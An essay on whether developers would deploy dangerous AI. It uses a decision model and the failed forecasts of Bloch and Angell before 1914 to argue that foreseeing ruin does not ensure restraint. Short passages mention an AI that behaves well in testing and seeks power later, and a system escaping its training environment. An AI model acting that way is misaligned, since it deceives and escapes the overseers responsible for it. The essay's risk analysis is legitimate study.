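# Will Anyone Deploy Dangerous AI? Why a Correct Forecast of the Danger Can Mislead About the Decision

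## The argument from ruin to restraint

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), signed a statement that ranked AI among the risks of human extinction. Most discussion of that risk is about what an advanced system would do once deployed, and whether anyone could then stop it. Whether people would deploy a dangerous system at all is a separate question. A common answer is that they wouldn't, because a government or company that caused a catastrophe would be ruined along with everyone else, and so has every reason to hold back. This inference from ruin to restraint is the argument from ruin.

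The argument from ruin to restraint combines two kinds of prediction. A mechanism forecast is a prediction of what would happen if someone took a certain action, such as starting a war or deploying an AI system. A behavioural forecast is a prediction of whether anyone will take that action. A forecaster can be right about the mechanism and wrong about the behaviour.

American intelligence analysts made this mistake in 1962. On 19 September they issued an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged that an offensive base there might provoke the United States to intervene, that Moscow evidently knew this, and that Soviet leaders were therefore unlikely to send long-range missiles. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October showed the missiles in place. Kent (1964), who headed the board responsible for the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that the analysts had read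 the American mood correctly, as the crisis showed, but had misjudged Khrushchev. He thought that when an opponent makes a move that looks suicidal from outside, and hard evidence of it is missing, an analyst will "probably misestimate him every time". Kent had an interest in finding the error excusable, and Smith, in a later CIA article, *Cuban Missile Crisis*, treats his essay as a defence of a flawed judgment. But even if the error was inexcusable, the analysts still judged the American reaction correctly and the Soviet decision wrongly.

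### What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether by public release or inside the organisation that built it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats a system as deployed when it leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains influence in the real world, even if it does so through people who follow its instructions. He adds that there is often no single moment of deployment, since an organisation may increase a system's influence gradually.

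Internal use has to count as deployment, because it will probably come first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research and development, in which a system helps to build its successors, as one of the most consequential internal uses. Such a system could do harm even if no customer ever used it. If "deployment" meant only public release, a forecast of restraint could come true while companies went ahead with the most dangerous use in private.

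Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including permanent loss of human control over AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts only the irreversible loss of control, and treats part of the danger as a risk that accumulates for as long as a model is in use. A constant risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. So a company that runs a model internally for a year without releasing it to the public still takes most or all of that year's risk.

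The argument from ruin doesn't address one route to catastrophe, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence nobody meant to give it. Somebody decided to train that system, but fear of deploying it would have prevented nothing because nobody decided to deploy it.

### The four premises

The plainest statement of the argument comes from an undated dialogue, *People will try to make ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A character named Bob holds that people won't build such a thing if it would kill them. He expects the danger to become obvious years ahead and small disasters to come before large ones. Since nobody wants to die, people will coordinate at that point. (The dialogue's other character, Alice, rejects all of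 this.)

Carlsmith makes a stronger case for it, though he too ends up unconvinced. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. Similarly, a robot that can't tell a cat from rubbish is hard to sell. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. And when a failure could kill the people who made the decision, as with an engineered doomsday virus, they have about the strongest possible incentive to prevent it. These are good reasons to expect caution by default.

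Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Deployment would probably be ruinous.
2. Those who decide will know this in time.
3. They will weigh ruin above what they gain by deploying or lose by holding back.
4. Their restraint will settle the matter, because no rival or subordinate will act instead.

Therefore nobody will deploy dangerous AI.

Only premise 1 is a mechanism forecast. Engineers and experimenters can test it, at least in part, without knowing anything about the people in charge. The other three premises are about what those people believe, what they want, and who else could act. Even proving premise 1 beyond doubt would add little support for the conclusion, except to the extent that the proof reached and convinced the decision-makers and their rivals.

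Premise 2 contains a deadline, which is easy to miss in the comparison with aircraft because a bad plane crashes early and in public. Carlsmith worries about a system that is useful and well behaved throughout testing and seeks power only later, when circumstances change or it has more to gain. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, adds that the risks are so uncertain that developers can easily persuade themselves they will find a sufficient solution. People who go ahead because their estimate of the danger is too low are underrating ruin.

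Premise 3 can fail even when the estimate is accurate. People who deploy a system despite believing the danger is serious are accepting ruin, even if they don't want it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. This person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is the dangerous one, and values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1 percent chance of losing that future is therefore as bad as losing less than a tenth of their career. They would lose far more than that by calling off the project, so they deploy. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, and this calculation leaves out nearly all of that harm.

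Carlsmith observes that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, a cause, and even scientific discovery, so the risk an act poses to the actor's life is weak evidence that no one will do it. He limits the point mainly to small risks taken for large rewards, and it gives little reason to expect anyone to accept near-certain death.

At premise 4, one actor's caution may not matter. An employee who recognises the danger may reason that the company will go on without them, and that if the company closed, a competitor would take its place. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* sets out this reasoning and then warns against relying on it too heavily, although some people in AI laboratories give it as their reason for carrying on. If ten independent actors each have a 5 percent chance of deploying a ruinous system, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent.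 Real actors are not independent, since they watch each other and read the same research, but a forecast about the most careful one is still a poor guide to what the group will do.

### A rule for the decision

Premises 2 to 4 fit into one inequality. An actor deploys when

(1 − r)G − rL > H

Here r is the actor's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, G is the gain if all goes well, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and H is the value of holding back, which is negative if a rival would then win. Solving for r shows that the actor deploys when r is below (G − H)/(G + L).

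Suppose the true risk is 30 percent, success has a value of 100 and a catastrophe has a value of −400. If the actor has nothing to fear from waiting, H is 0 and the tolerable risk is 100/500, or 20 percent, so an actor who knows the true risk holds back. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | r | G | L | H | Value of deploying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, no rival | 0.3 | 100 | 400 | 0 | −50 | Hold back |
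| Danger underrated | 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 50 | Deploy |
| Larger prize | 0.3 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 20 | Deploy |
| Rival would win | 0.3 | 100 | 400 | −100 | −50 | Deploy |

The system is equally dangerous in every row. In the last row, the actor expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by waiting.

A larger L lowers the tolerable risk, which is the intuition behind the argument from ruin, but this assumes that H stays fixed. If a rival is certain to deploy an equally risky system unless the actor moves first, waiting carries the same chance of the same catastrophe, so rL appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a model of an AI race on this cancellation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) includes a case where two states see that racing will likely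 end in ruin and race anyway. Whether the danger gives an actor reason to hold back then depends on how certain the rival's move is, which is itself a behavioural forecast.

H can be low even without a rival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of deploying a superintelligent system against the dangers it might remove, such as nuclear war. If the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year as safety work advances, and humanity's other extinction risks run at 0.1 percent a year, then on Binder's assumptions the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has dropped to about 1 percent. But a government cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1 percent, its best time to deploy under the same formula is when the deployment risk is still about 9 percent.

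Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a far higher figure. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everyone at once. In the rule above, G is 1,400, L is 0, and H is 40, so launching lengthens expected life whenever the risk of failure is below about 97 percent. If success brought only 60 years, the threshold would drop to one third. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that the only options are to launch now or never. When he also lets people wait for safer methods, delay is often the best choice in his models. He does not predict what anyone will do, but a leader who reasoned this way could know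 well beforehand that deployment would probably be ruinous and still deploy.

The rule is a simplification. Nobody has to do the arithmetic, and the people in a company or government rarely agree about r. The rule is useful for showing which quantity a given reason for optimism or pessimism is about.

### Impossible, irrational, unlikely

People who reason from ruin to restraint often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that the act is impossible, that it is irrational, and that it is unlikely.

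An act is impossible if nobody has the means to do it. That an act would be ruinous doesn't by itself show that nobody can do it. A state may lack the money for a long war, or a company the computing power for a certain model, but those limits hold whether or not the result would be terrible. Fear of ruin can restrain only those who are able to act.

Whether an act is irrational depends on whose interests and information we consider. Under the rule, deploying is irrational for an actor if, on a reasonable estimate of r, it is worth less to that actor than holding back. A deployment can therefore be terrible for humanity even though it is a sensible choice for the company that makes it.

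Calling an act "unlikely" is a forecast of behaviour and requires a probability. That an act is irrational makes it unlikely only if the particular people involved estimate the danger well, act on their estimates, and have no rival who is less careful. Scholars of war have long studied this gap. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet keep happening, and sorts the explanations into three groups. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, or they may weigh the costs sensibly and still fight. Fearon also accepts part of the argument from ruin. Because war is costly, both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting, and anyone who expects war between rational states has to explain why they would fail to find one. The cost gives states a reason to look for a bargain but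 doesn't guarantee that they will reach one.

The main historical test of this argument is the outbreak of war in 1914. Before the First World War, Ivan Bloch, a financier in the Russian Empire, and Norman Angell, a British writer, warned that a war between the great powers would ruin or impoverish those who fought it. As the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out, Angell called war irrational, although readers have often taken him to mean that it had become impossible. Governments went to war anyway, and much of what the two men had predicted came true.

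## What Bloch and Angell predicted before 1914

In the years before the First World War, several writers claimed that war between the great powers had become impossible, or that it could no longer serve any purpose. Either claim is an impossibility thesis. People often treated the two as the same claim.

Bloch made both claims in the same book. He had given up banking in Warsaw and spent eight years studying how a future war would go. His findings filled six volumes, and English readers mostly met them through an abridgment of the last one, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899). The abridgment opens with a long conversation between Bloch and W. T. Stead, a British journalist and editor, which Stead described as a free rendering. Stead chose the English title because he thought it suited the contents better than Bloch's own, *The Future of War*. Bloch did use the word "impossible" himself, but Stead's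 title made it more prominent.

### Bloch's reasoning, from the rifle to revolution

Bloch starts with the rifle. In 1870 a soldier firing at a distant target had to aim high and drop the ball onto it, so the ball passed over people's heads for most of its flight. By the 1890s rifles fired almost flat, and a bullet would hit whatever stood in the first 660 yards of its path. A soldier could fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Because bullets were getting smaller, he could also carry more of them: 84 in 1877, 170 by the late 1890s, and perhaps 575 if calibres shrank to 3 millimetres. Smokeless powder let him see his targets, who could no longer tell where the shots came from.

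Artillery had improved even more. Bloch put the French artillery of 1891 at 116 times the power of the artillery that fought in 1870, because each gun was twenty times as effective and France had 4,512 guns instead of 780. Artillery had inflicted losses of 9 percent in 1870, so if losses rose in proportion to the effectiveness of each gun, they would now be 180 percent. Bloch admitted that such results looked absurd, but he took them to mean that the powers could kill several times more men than they could put in the field. His calculations don't account for soldiers lying down, spreading out and digging in under fire.

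Bloch expected soldiers to dig in. He cites a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed a fire zone only 300 yards wide. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told Stead. He expected commanders to attack in the old way at first, lose men on a terrible scale, and only then give up. After that, the armies would face each other across a strip of ground that nobody could cross alive, and neither would be able to deliver a decisive blow.

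Bloch therefore expected a long war, and cites Moltke, the Prussian field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, for the view that it could not be decided in less than two years. The two alliances that divided the continent would mobilise about 10.4 million men, and more than half of the French and German troops would be reservists called up from farms and factories. Bloch thought that sharpshooters would shoot the officers first, that most officers would be dead within weeks, and that their armies would then decay into mobs.

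Bloch considered the economic obstacle by far the most serious. Keeping a soldier in the field cost about 8 shillings a day. For ten million men that came to £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, before any other expense. He estimated that all the European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had together cost about £1,250 million. He expected government bonds and other securities to lose between a quarter and a half of their value when war broke out, which would make new loans hard to float. Governments would fall back on forced loans and paper money, prices would rise, and the daily cost of a soldier might go from 8 shillings to 20.

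Bloch expected food to run short at the same time. With only its own wheat, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days of 1895. War with Russia would cut off a major supplier, mobilisation would take away at least half of the strong farm workers, and troop trains would fill the railways. Hunger would begin in the industrial cities, where socialist parties were strongest. If the war lasted most of a year, Bloch expected general bankruptcy and famine, followed by revolution, in the winning countries as well as the losing ones. He wondered whether the armies of western Europe, with most of their old officers dead, would agree to give up their weapons when the war ended.

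Nearly every step in this chain is a mechanism forecast.

### What Bloch meant by "impossible"

Stead objected to the word "impossible", since everything Bloch was saying assumed that people would make war. Bloch agreed at once that nations could plunge themselves and their neighbours into a series of catastrophes. But he meant that a modern state could not carry on a great war with any prospect of defeating its enemy on the battlefield, and that even the victor would destroy its own resources and society. He conceded that it was perhaps more accurate to say that war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide".

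In this version, Bloch's thesis is that war would be futile and ruinous, which does not rule out a government trying it. But later in the conversation he withdraws that concession, saying that a war states can wage only by committing suicide "cannot be waged at all, for no nation willingly commits suicide". In this argument from ruin, made fifteen years before the war, Bloch treats a nation as one person who both decides to fight and dies in the fighting.

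Bloch takes the same step when he talks about experts. He had discussed his findings with officers in many countries and reported that they broadly accepted his account of future warfare. At his request, the Tsar had the book sent to the Minister of War for a council of experts to examine. They found some mistakes but recommended it for all staff officers. When Stead asked whether the officers also agreed that war had become impossible, Bloch said no, that would be too much to expect, because it would leave them without an occupation. He added, "But as they have admitted the facts, we can draw our own conclusions."

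The officers were experts on rifles and guns, but they were also among the people whose behaviour Bloch was trying to predict, since they drew up the war plans and advised the ministers. If they accepted his facts and still believed war was possible, that was evidence that accepting the facts did not produce restraint. Bloch attributed their answer to self-interest, and he may well have been right, but a forecast of behaviour has to include self-interested people because they make decisions too.

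Bloch could remember only one serious attempt by a European government to work out the economic consequences of a modern war. A French minister, Burdeau, had appointed a committee of economists to find out how the population would get its bread. The military authorities protested, and the government suspended the inquiry indefinitely. Bloch said rulers thought about war much as people think about death, regarding it as unavoidable and refusing to consider what it would involve. This is a good reason to doubt the second premise of the argument from ruin, that those who decide will know the danger in time.

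When Stead remarked that nations don't always work out what a war will cost before fighting, Bloch agreed, and said that if they did they would seldom go to war. As an example, he cited an estimate that the United States could have bought and freed its slaves for £160 million, at £200 each, whereas the Civil War cost it £1,000 million. The estimate is too low, because £160 million would have freed only 800,000 people, and the 1860 census counted almost four million slaves. Freeing all of them at that price would have cost nearly £800 million, so the difference between that and the cost of the war was much smaller than Bloch believed. The example also undermines his conclusion, because a country that hasn't worked out what a war will cost can start a suicidal war without being willing to commit suicide.

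Bloch is more guarded in his own preface than in the conversation. He says that everyone can see how ruinous war would be, but that this is "no sufficient guarantee" against war breaking out suddenly, even against the wishes of those who take part. He expects war to become impracticable in time, and asks when governments and peoples will recognise this. He wanted the 1899 peace conference at The Hague to appoint soldiers and economists to investigate whether a great war was still feasible, and he was sure they would agree with him.

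Bloch's plainest forecast of how nations would behave comes near the end of the book, where he reviews the disputes that might start a great war. He argued that France had no ally for an offensive war to recover Alsace and Lorraine, and that Germany could not think of attacking France and would gain nothing from attacking Russia. A war over the Eastern question, the dispute about the Ottoman Empire's lands in south-eastern Europe, would bring neither Russia nor Austria enough to make up for its losses, and would probably draw in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. He concluded that none of the reasonable causes of war was probable. He also could not suppose that nations would exterminate each other "to avenge offences committed by individuals belonging to one nation" against individuals belonging to another.

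In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Russia mobilised, and the other great powers followed, with Italy joining in 1915. Bloch had identified the right region and nearly all the right participants, but he dismissed the danger because he could not see what anyone would gain from a war.

One war does not refute Bloch's statement that war was improbable. Suppose an observer in 1899 had put the chance of a great war at 5 percent a year. War would have been improbable in any single year, but the chance of one over the fifteen years to 1914 would have been about 54 percent. Bloch gave neither a probability nor a period. About a page after calling war improbable, he also wrote that if nothing changed, Europe faced either ruin from the armed peace or catastrophe from war. He seems to have thought that a great war was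 unlikely to begin soon and that the existing situation could not last, without combining the two judgments.

### Angell on the profits and the likelihood of war

Angell was more interested in trade than in weapons. In *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1909), he attacked an assumption he found behind the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. He thought both sides believed that a nation's prosperity depends on its political power, and that a strong state can therefore enrich itself at the expense of a weak one.

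Angell argues that conquest doesn't pay because modern wealth depends on credit and commercial contracts, which an army can't carry home. If German troops took London and looted the Bank of England, British credit would collapse, ruining the German merchants whose trade depended on it. A conqueror who wants to avoid this has to leave property with its owners, and so gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell says, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He compares conquest to multiplying a number by x and then dividing it by x, and says that Londoners would be no richer if the City of London annexed Hertfordshire.

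Angell supports this with bond prices. Belgian 3 percent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, so investors were lending to Belgium at about 3.1 percent and to Germany at about 3.7. Norway's 3.5 percent bonds stood at 102 and Russia's at 81. A country clearly didn't need a strong military of its own to have good credit, though Belgium's credit may have depended partly on other countries' armies. The great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty since 1839, and Belgium lost that security when Germany invaded in August 1914.

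Many contemporaries thought Angell had said there would be no war, so the First Balkan War seemed to prove him wrong. In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire. In a speech at Sheffield, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, mocked people who claimed that the danger of war had become an illusion. The *Review of Reviews* ran an article on "The Débâcle of Norman Angell", which accused him of lulling rich countries to sleep with a comfortable theory.

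Angell replied before the end of the year with *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), and printed both attacks at the front of the book. He wrote, "It is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits." He said he had always argued that war was "not only possible but extremely likely, so long as we remain as ignorant" about what it could achieve. The preface to the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion* repeats that the argument is "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile".

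The structure of the book supports these statements, which might otherwise look like a retreat because Angell made them after the criticism began. One of the book's three parts is about policy, including defence, and proposes to reduce the risk of attack by changing European opinion, which would make little sense if there were no risk. Angell also said he would support conscription in Britain if someone showed it to be necessary. His critics were therefore wrong about what he wrote.

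Angell still overstated his defence when he wrote that no responsible pacifist had ever called war impossible and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written a line to say so. The question of whether war was impossible had been on the title page of Bloch's English edition since 1899, and Stead's preface gives Bloch's answer as yes, calling a great war "a physical impossibility". Stead had helped to publicise Bloch's view, and he had also founded the *Review of Reviews*. His old magazine was therefore attacking Angell for a view much closer to Bloch's than to Angell's own.

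Angell used the word "impossible" about confiscation. A chapter title calls it an impossibility, and the synopsis says it is impossible for one nation to seize another's wealth or trade by force. The misreading is easy to understand, because a reader who accepts this claim and assumes that states fight for gain and know their own interests will conclude that states won't fight. But Angell did not assume that states know their own interests. His table of contents includes the line "Not the facts, but men's belief about facts, shapes their conduct."

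Angell therefore put his hopes in education, to be pursued alongside armaments. He argued that Europeans had given up duels and wars of religion after long discussion convinced them that force settled nothing in such matters, and that they could give up war in the same way. He set no date for this. By October 1913, ten months before war came, his book was on sale in twelve countries besides the United States, and Chinese, Arabic and several Indian editions were on the way.

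This is consistent with his theory, since he had said that war was likely while ignorance lasted. But the theory is hard to test, because he could count any war as proof that people had not yet understood. His prediction about the Balkan states was easier to test. He wrote in 1912 that if they used their victory to exploit the people they now ruled, and used force against one another, they would share the fate of the Turks. In June 1913 Bulgaria attacked its former allies, and it lost much of the territory it had just won.

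### Predictions that there would be no war

Some people did expect weapons or money to end war. Rudyard Kipling had written to Stead that war would stop by itself once somebody invented a machine certain to kill half the combatants in every battle. Bloch thought the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where British and Egyptian troops shot down a Sudanese army, had come close to Kipling's figure. He thought the survivors would never face modern rifles again. But he also expected terrible bloodshed until people had experienced what their weapons could do, which implies that fear restrains armies only after at least one disaster.

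David Starr Jordan, a zoologist and the first president of Stanford University, made the prediction that Angell denied making. In *What Shall We Say*, a set of short pieces he had collected by 1913, he wrote that the "Great War of Europe", always threatening, "will never come" and was, humanly speaking, impossible. His main reason was debt, because he believed that the bankers who held Europe's war loans had the final say over war and peace, barring accidents. The Balkan War was already evidence against this. Churchill pointed out in his Sheffield speech that it had broken out although "the whole force of the money power" was working to prevent it.

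Jordan also hedged. He granted that war was physically possible, since reckless men were capable of any evil, and that "some half-crazed archduke" or a harassed minister might start a European war while only half aware of what he was doing. But he gave no idea of how likely such an accident was, so his forecast is of little use for judging how likely war was.

In March 1914, less than five months before war broke out in Europe, *The Spectator* (1914) reviewed a collection of Jordan's writings, praising his wish for peace but complaining of his "glaring fallacies". The magazine singled out his claim that there is no war where there are no soldiers. It replied that armed farmers had recently fought a war in South Africa, and that Jordan had forgotten the history of his own country's civil war.

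### The forecasts against the war

The table sets the main claims against what happened. The figures for the war are rounded, and estimates of deaths and costs vary.

| Forecaster | Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch | Firepower will drive armies into trenches and stop attacks | Mechanism | Right. A western front of about 700 km moved little from late 1914 to March 1918 |
| Bloch | The war will last at least two years | Mechanism | Right. It lasted four years and three months |
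| Bloch | Early attacks will bring slaughter on a new scale | Mechanism | Right. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, and 9 to 10 million soldiers in the whole war |
| Bloch | Disease will kill more soldiers than weapons do | Mechanism | Wrong. About two thirds of military deaths came in battle |
| Bloch | Five continental powers will spend at least £4.2 million a day | Mechanism | Right as a minimum. The same five spent about £15 million a day |
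| Bloch | Bankruptcy and famine will follow if war lasts most of a year | Mechanism | Wrong on timing. No great power collapsed until Russia did, after 31 months |
| Bloch | Hunger will decide the war, not battle | Mechanism | Partly right. Estimates of German civilian deaths linked to the blockade run from about 400,000 to 760,000, but Allied armies also beat Germany in the field |
| Bloch | Russia has least to fear | Mechanism | Wrong. Its monarchy fell first, in March 1917 |
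| Bloch | Society will break up, even among the victors | Mechanism | Half right. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires fell. Britain, France and Italy kept their forms of government |
| Bloch | No reasonable cause of a great war is probable | Behaviour | War came after fifteen years |
| Bloch | A great war will start only after the harvest | Behaviour | Nearly right. It began around 1 August, with much of the harvest still in the fields |
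| Angell | Victory will not enrich the victor | Mechanism | Largely right for this war. Britain's national debt rose from about £0.65 billion to over £7 billion |
| Angell | A military power cannot destroy or capture trade | Mechanism | Wrong. The British blockade cut German imports by more than half |
| Angell | War is extremely likely while people misunderstand it | Behaviour | Consistent with 1914, but hard to test |
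| Jordan | The great war of Europe will never come | Behaviour | Wrong within about a year |

Counting the rows would overstate Bloch's accuracy, because several of his correct predictions follow from one another. If attacks fail, armies dig in, and the war becomes long and expensive. Still, this was a major success, and he published it fifteen years before the war. The World Peace Foundation, a peace organisation in Boston, issued an edition of Bloch's *The Future of War* in the year the war began, and the US Army's staff college reprinted it decades later. An online introduction to *Modern Weapons and Modern War* (1900), another edition of the English abridgment, calls his forecast of the stalemate almost flawless. That is fair for the stalemate of 1915 to 1917, but not for the end of the war, when armies broke through in 1918.

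Bloch also got some details wrong. He called the magazine rifle the outward sign of the end of war, but artillery caused most of the casualties. He told Stead that ammunition would never run short, but every major army was short of shells within months of the war's start. Stead had doubted him and thought a shortage might bring back the bayonet, which it did not.

### What the misses do to the word "impossible"

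Bloch's most important mistake was about how long states could last in a war. Stead had raised the right objections in 1899. He suggested that governments could borrow and print money. Bloch answered that they would try, but they would struggle to sell bonds in a falling market, and paper money would raise prices. Stead also asked whether a lack of money had ever stopped a war. He remembered that in 1876 Lord Derby, the British foreign secretary, had felt sure that Russia would not fight for Bulgaria because its finances were so weak. Russia went to war the next year. Bloch replied that such precedents did not apply to a society organised on credit, although the Russian war had begun only twenty-two years earlier.

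When the crisis came in 1914, prices on the stock exchanges fell, as Bloch had expected, and the exchanges closed. London's stayed shut for five months. Governments stopped or restricted the exchange of paper money for gold. They borrowed from their own citizens, raised taxes and printed money, and the Allies borrowed heavily in the United States. The economist Ernest Bogart, in *Direct and Indirect Costs of the Great World War* (1919), put the direct cost to Bloch's five continental powers at about $118 billion, or £24 billion. That is between three and four times what Bloch's figure of £4 million a day for the five together would give for a war of the same length, though part of the difference is inflation. Bloch had asked whether even the richest of the five could bear spending at that rate, but all of those at war bore a good deal more for over two years.

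War uses up steel, grain and labour, and a government that can tax, print money and requisition can keep supplying these to the front long after its finances have deteriorated. Bloch instead thought of money as something a state must find before it can fight. He correctly predicted inflation, but it did not stop the armies as he expected.

Bloch had noticed that Germany could not feed itself in normal times, but he underestimated how much hunger people would endure before they stopped a war. Women, children and prisoners of war replaced many of the missing farm workers, and Germany began to ration bread early in 1915. Harvests still fell and people went hungry, most of all in the winter of 1916–17, when they ate turnips instead of potatoes. Germany fought for almost two more years after that winter.

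Bloch was most badly wrong about Russia. He argued that once exports stopped, Russians would be more likely to suffer from too much food than too little. But his chapter on Russia also gave a reason to doubt this, because it warned that troops and munitions would take up the railways' rolling stock, making it extremely difficult to supply even the army with bread. In the winter of 1916–17 Russia still had grain, but too little of it reached the cities. Protests over bread in the capital, Petrograd, grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy.

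Bloch's only argument that could have shown a long war to be impossible in the ordinary sense was that money and food would run out within a year or so. That argument failed, and its failure matters more for judging his claim that such a war was impossible than everything he got right. If the belligerents had gone bankrupt in 1915, the war would have ended with far fewer dead and perhaps fewer fallen empires. Because they could keep their armies paid and fed, the destruction went on for another three years.

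Angell's mistakes concern the other impossibility thesis, that war can no longer serve any purpose. He was right that the First World War did not pay. But he had argued that conquest could not pay under modern conditions, because a conqueror who seized wealth would destroy the credit behind it. The German occupation of Belgium showed that a conqueror could extract wealth without keeping the country's credit healthy. Germany demanded 40 million francs a month from the Belgian provinces, later 60 million, and stripped factories of machinery for its own use.

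In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied this occupation and several others, including Germany's control of western Europe from 1940 to 1944 and Soviet control of eastern Europe after 1945. He found that a ruthless occupier could often take far more from an industrial society than it spent on controlling it. Modern economies produce far more than people need to survive, and most people will keep working under occupation rather than risk their lives. During the Second World War, Germany extracted payments from France equal to roughly a third of French national income.

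Liberman compares what occupiers took with what it cost them to hold the territory. He does not show that the wars themselves were profitable, and Germany lost both of its wars. His evidence still weakens Angell's hope that governments would give up conquest once they understood its economics. A government prepared to use enough force, and confident of winning quickly, could understand the economics and still see something to gain.

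## Why governments went to war in 1914

Historians have given two main explanations of why the prospect of ruin did not restrain governments in 1914. One is that leaders underrated the ruin because they expected a short war. The other is that many leaders foresaw much of it and accepted it because they thought peace would be worse. Leaders' confidential letters and plans are the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. They should show that leaders expected to win quickly if the first is right, and that they dreaded the war but chose it anyway if the second is.

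The crisis lasted about five weeks. After the assassination in Sarajevo on 28 June, Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and asked its ally Germany for support. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it decided. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France on 3 August. When German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, Britain declared war on Germany.

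### The short-war illusion

Lancelot Farrar, a historian of German policy, popularised the idea of a general "short-war illusion". According to Morgan-Owen (2025) in *Imagined War*, this became the standard view in the 1970s and 1980s, along with the idea that armies had fallen for a "cult of the offensive". The political scientist Jack Snyder found a bias towards attack in the French, German and Russian war plans. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that faith in attack had spread through Europe's armies and much of its public, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways all favoured the defender.

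Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, even thought that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch counted men crossing open ground as equal to men firing from a trench.

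Leaders who think attack is easy will think that conquest requires little sacrifice and that delay is dangerous. On 29 July Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera argues that the belief that attack was easy made governments quicker to mobilise, more willing to present each other with faits accomplis, and more secretive about their plans. Without it, he thinks, German leaders would have found expansion less urgent and less plausible.

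Many optimistic statements support him. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. The ambassador's report is the better evidence, because a ruler sending men to war will sound confident whatever he believes. According to Morgan-Owen, even the phrase about the war "being over by Christmas" began as a reproach to British men who had not yet enlisted.

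Better evidence comes from the Prussian War Ministry, which controlled the German army's organisation and supplies. Oliver Stein, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, writes that the Ministry assumed a modern economy was so sensitive that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. When the General Staff asked for long-term stockpiles of food and ammunition, the Ministry blocked them, which officials who expected a long war would hardly have done. The Ministry shared Bloch's belief that modern economies were fragile, but concluded that the war would be short.

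### Evidence that leaders expected a long war

Stig Förster's *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) examines why professional soldiers who thought themselves the best in the world could not prevent a long war. According to Morgan-Owen, Förster concludes that Germany's military leaders had private doubts but risked war partly to protect their high standing in society, which depended on their claim to be able to deliver victories. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* uses newly available archives to argue that German decision-makers consciously risked war to improve their country's worsening position, and that some soldiers wanted war for its own sake.

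Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, makes the strongest claim, that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. On his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, did not misjudge modern war, and did not lose control of events at the end.

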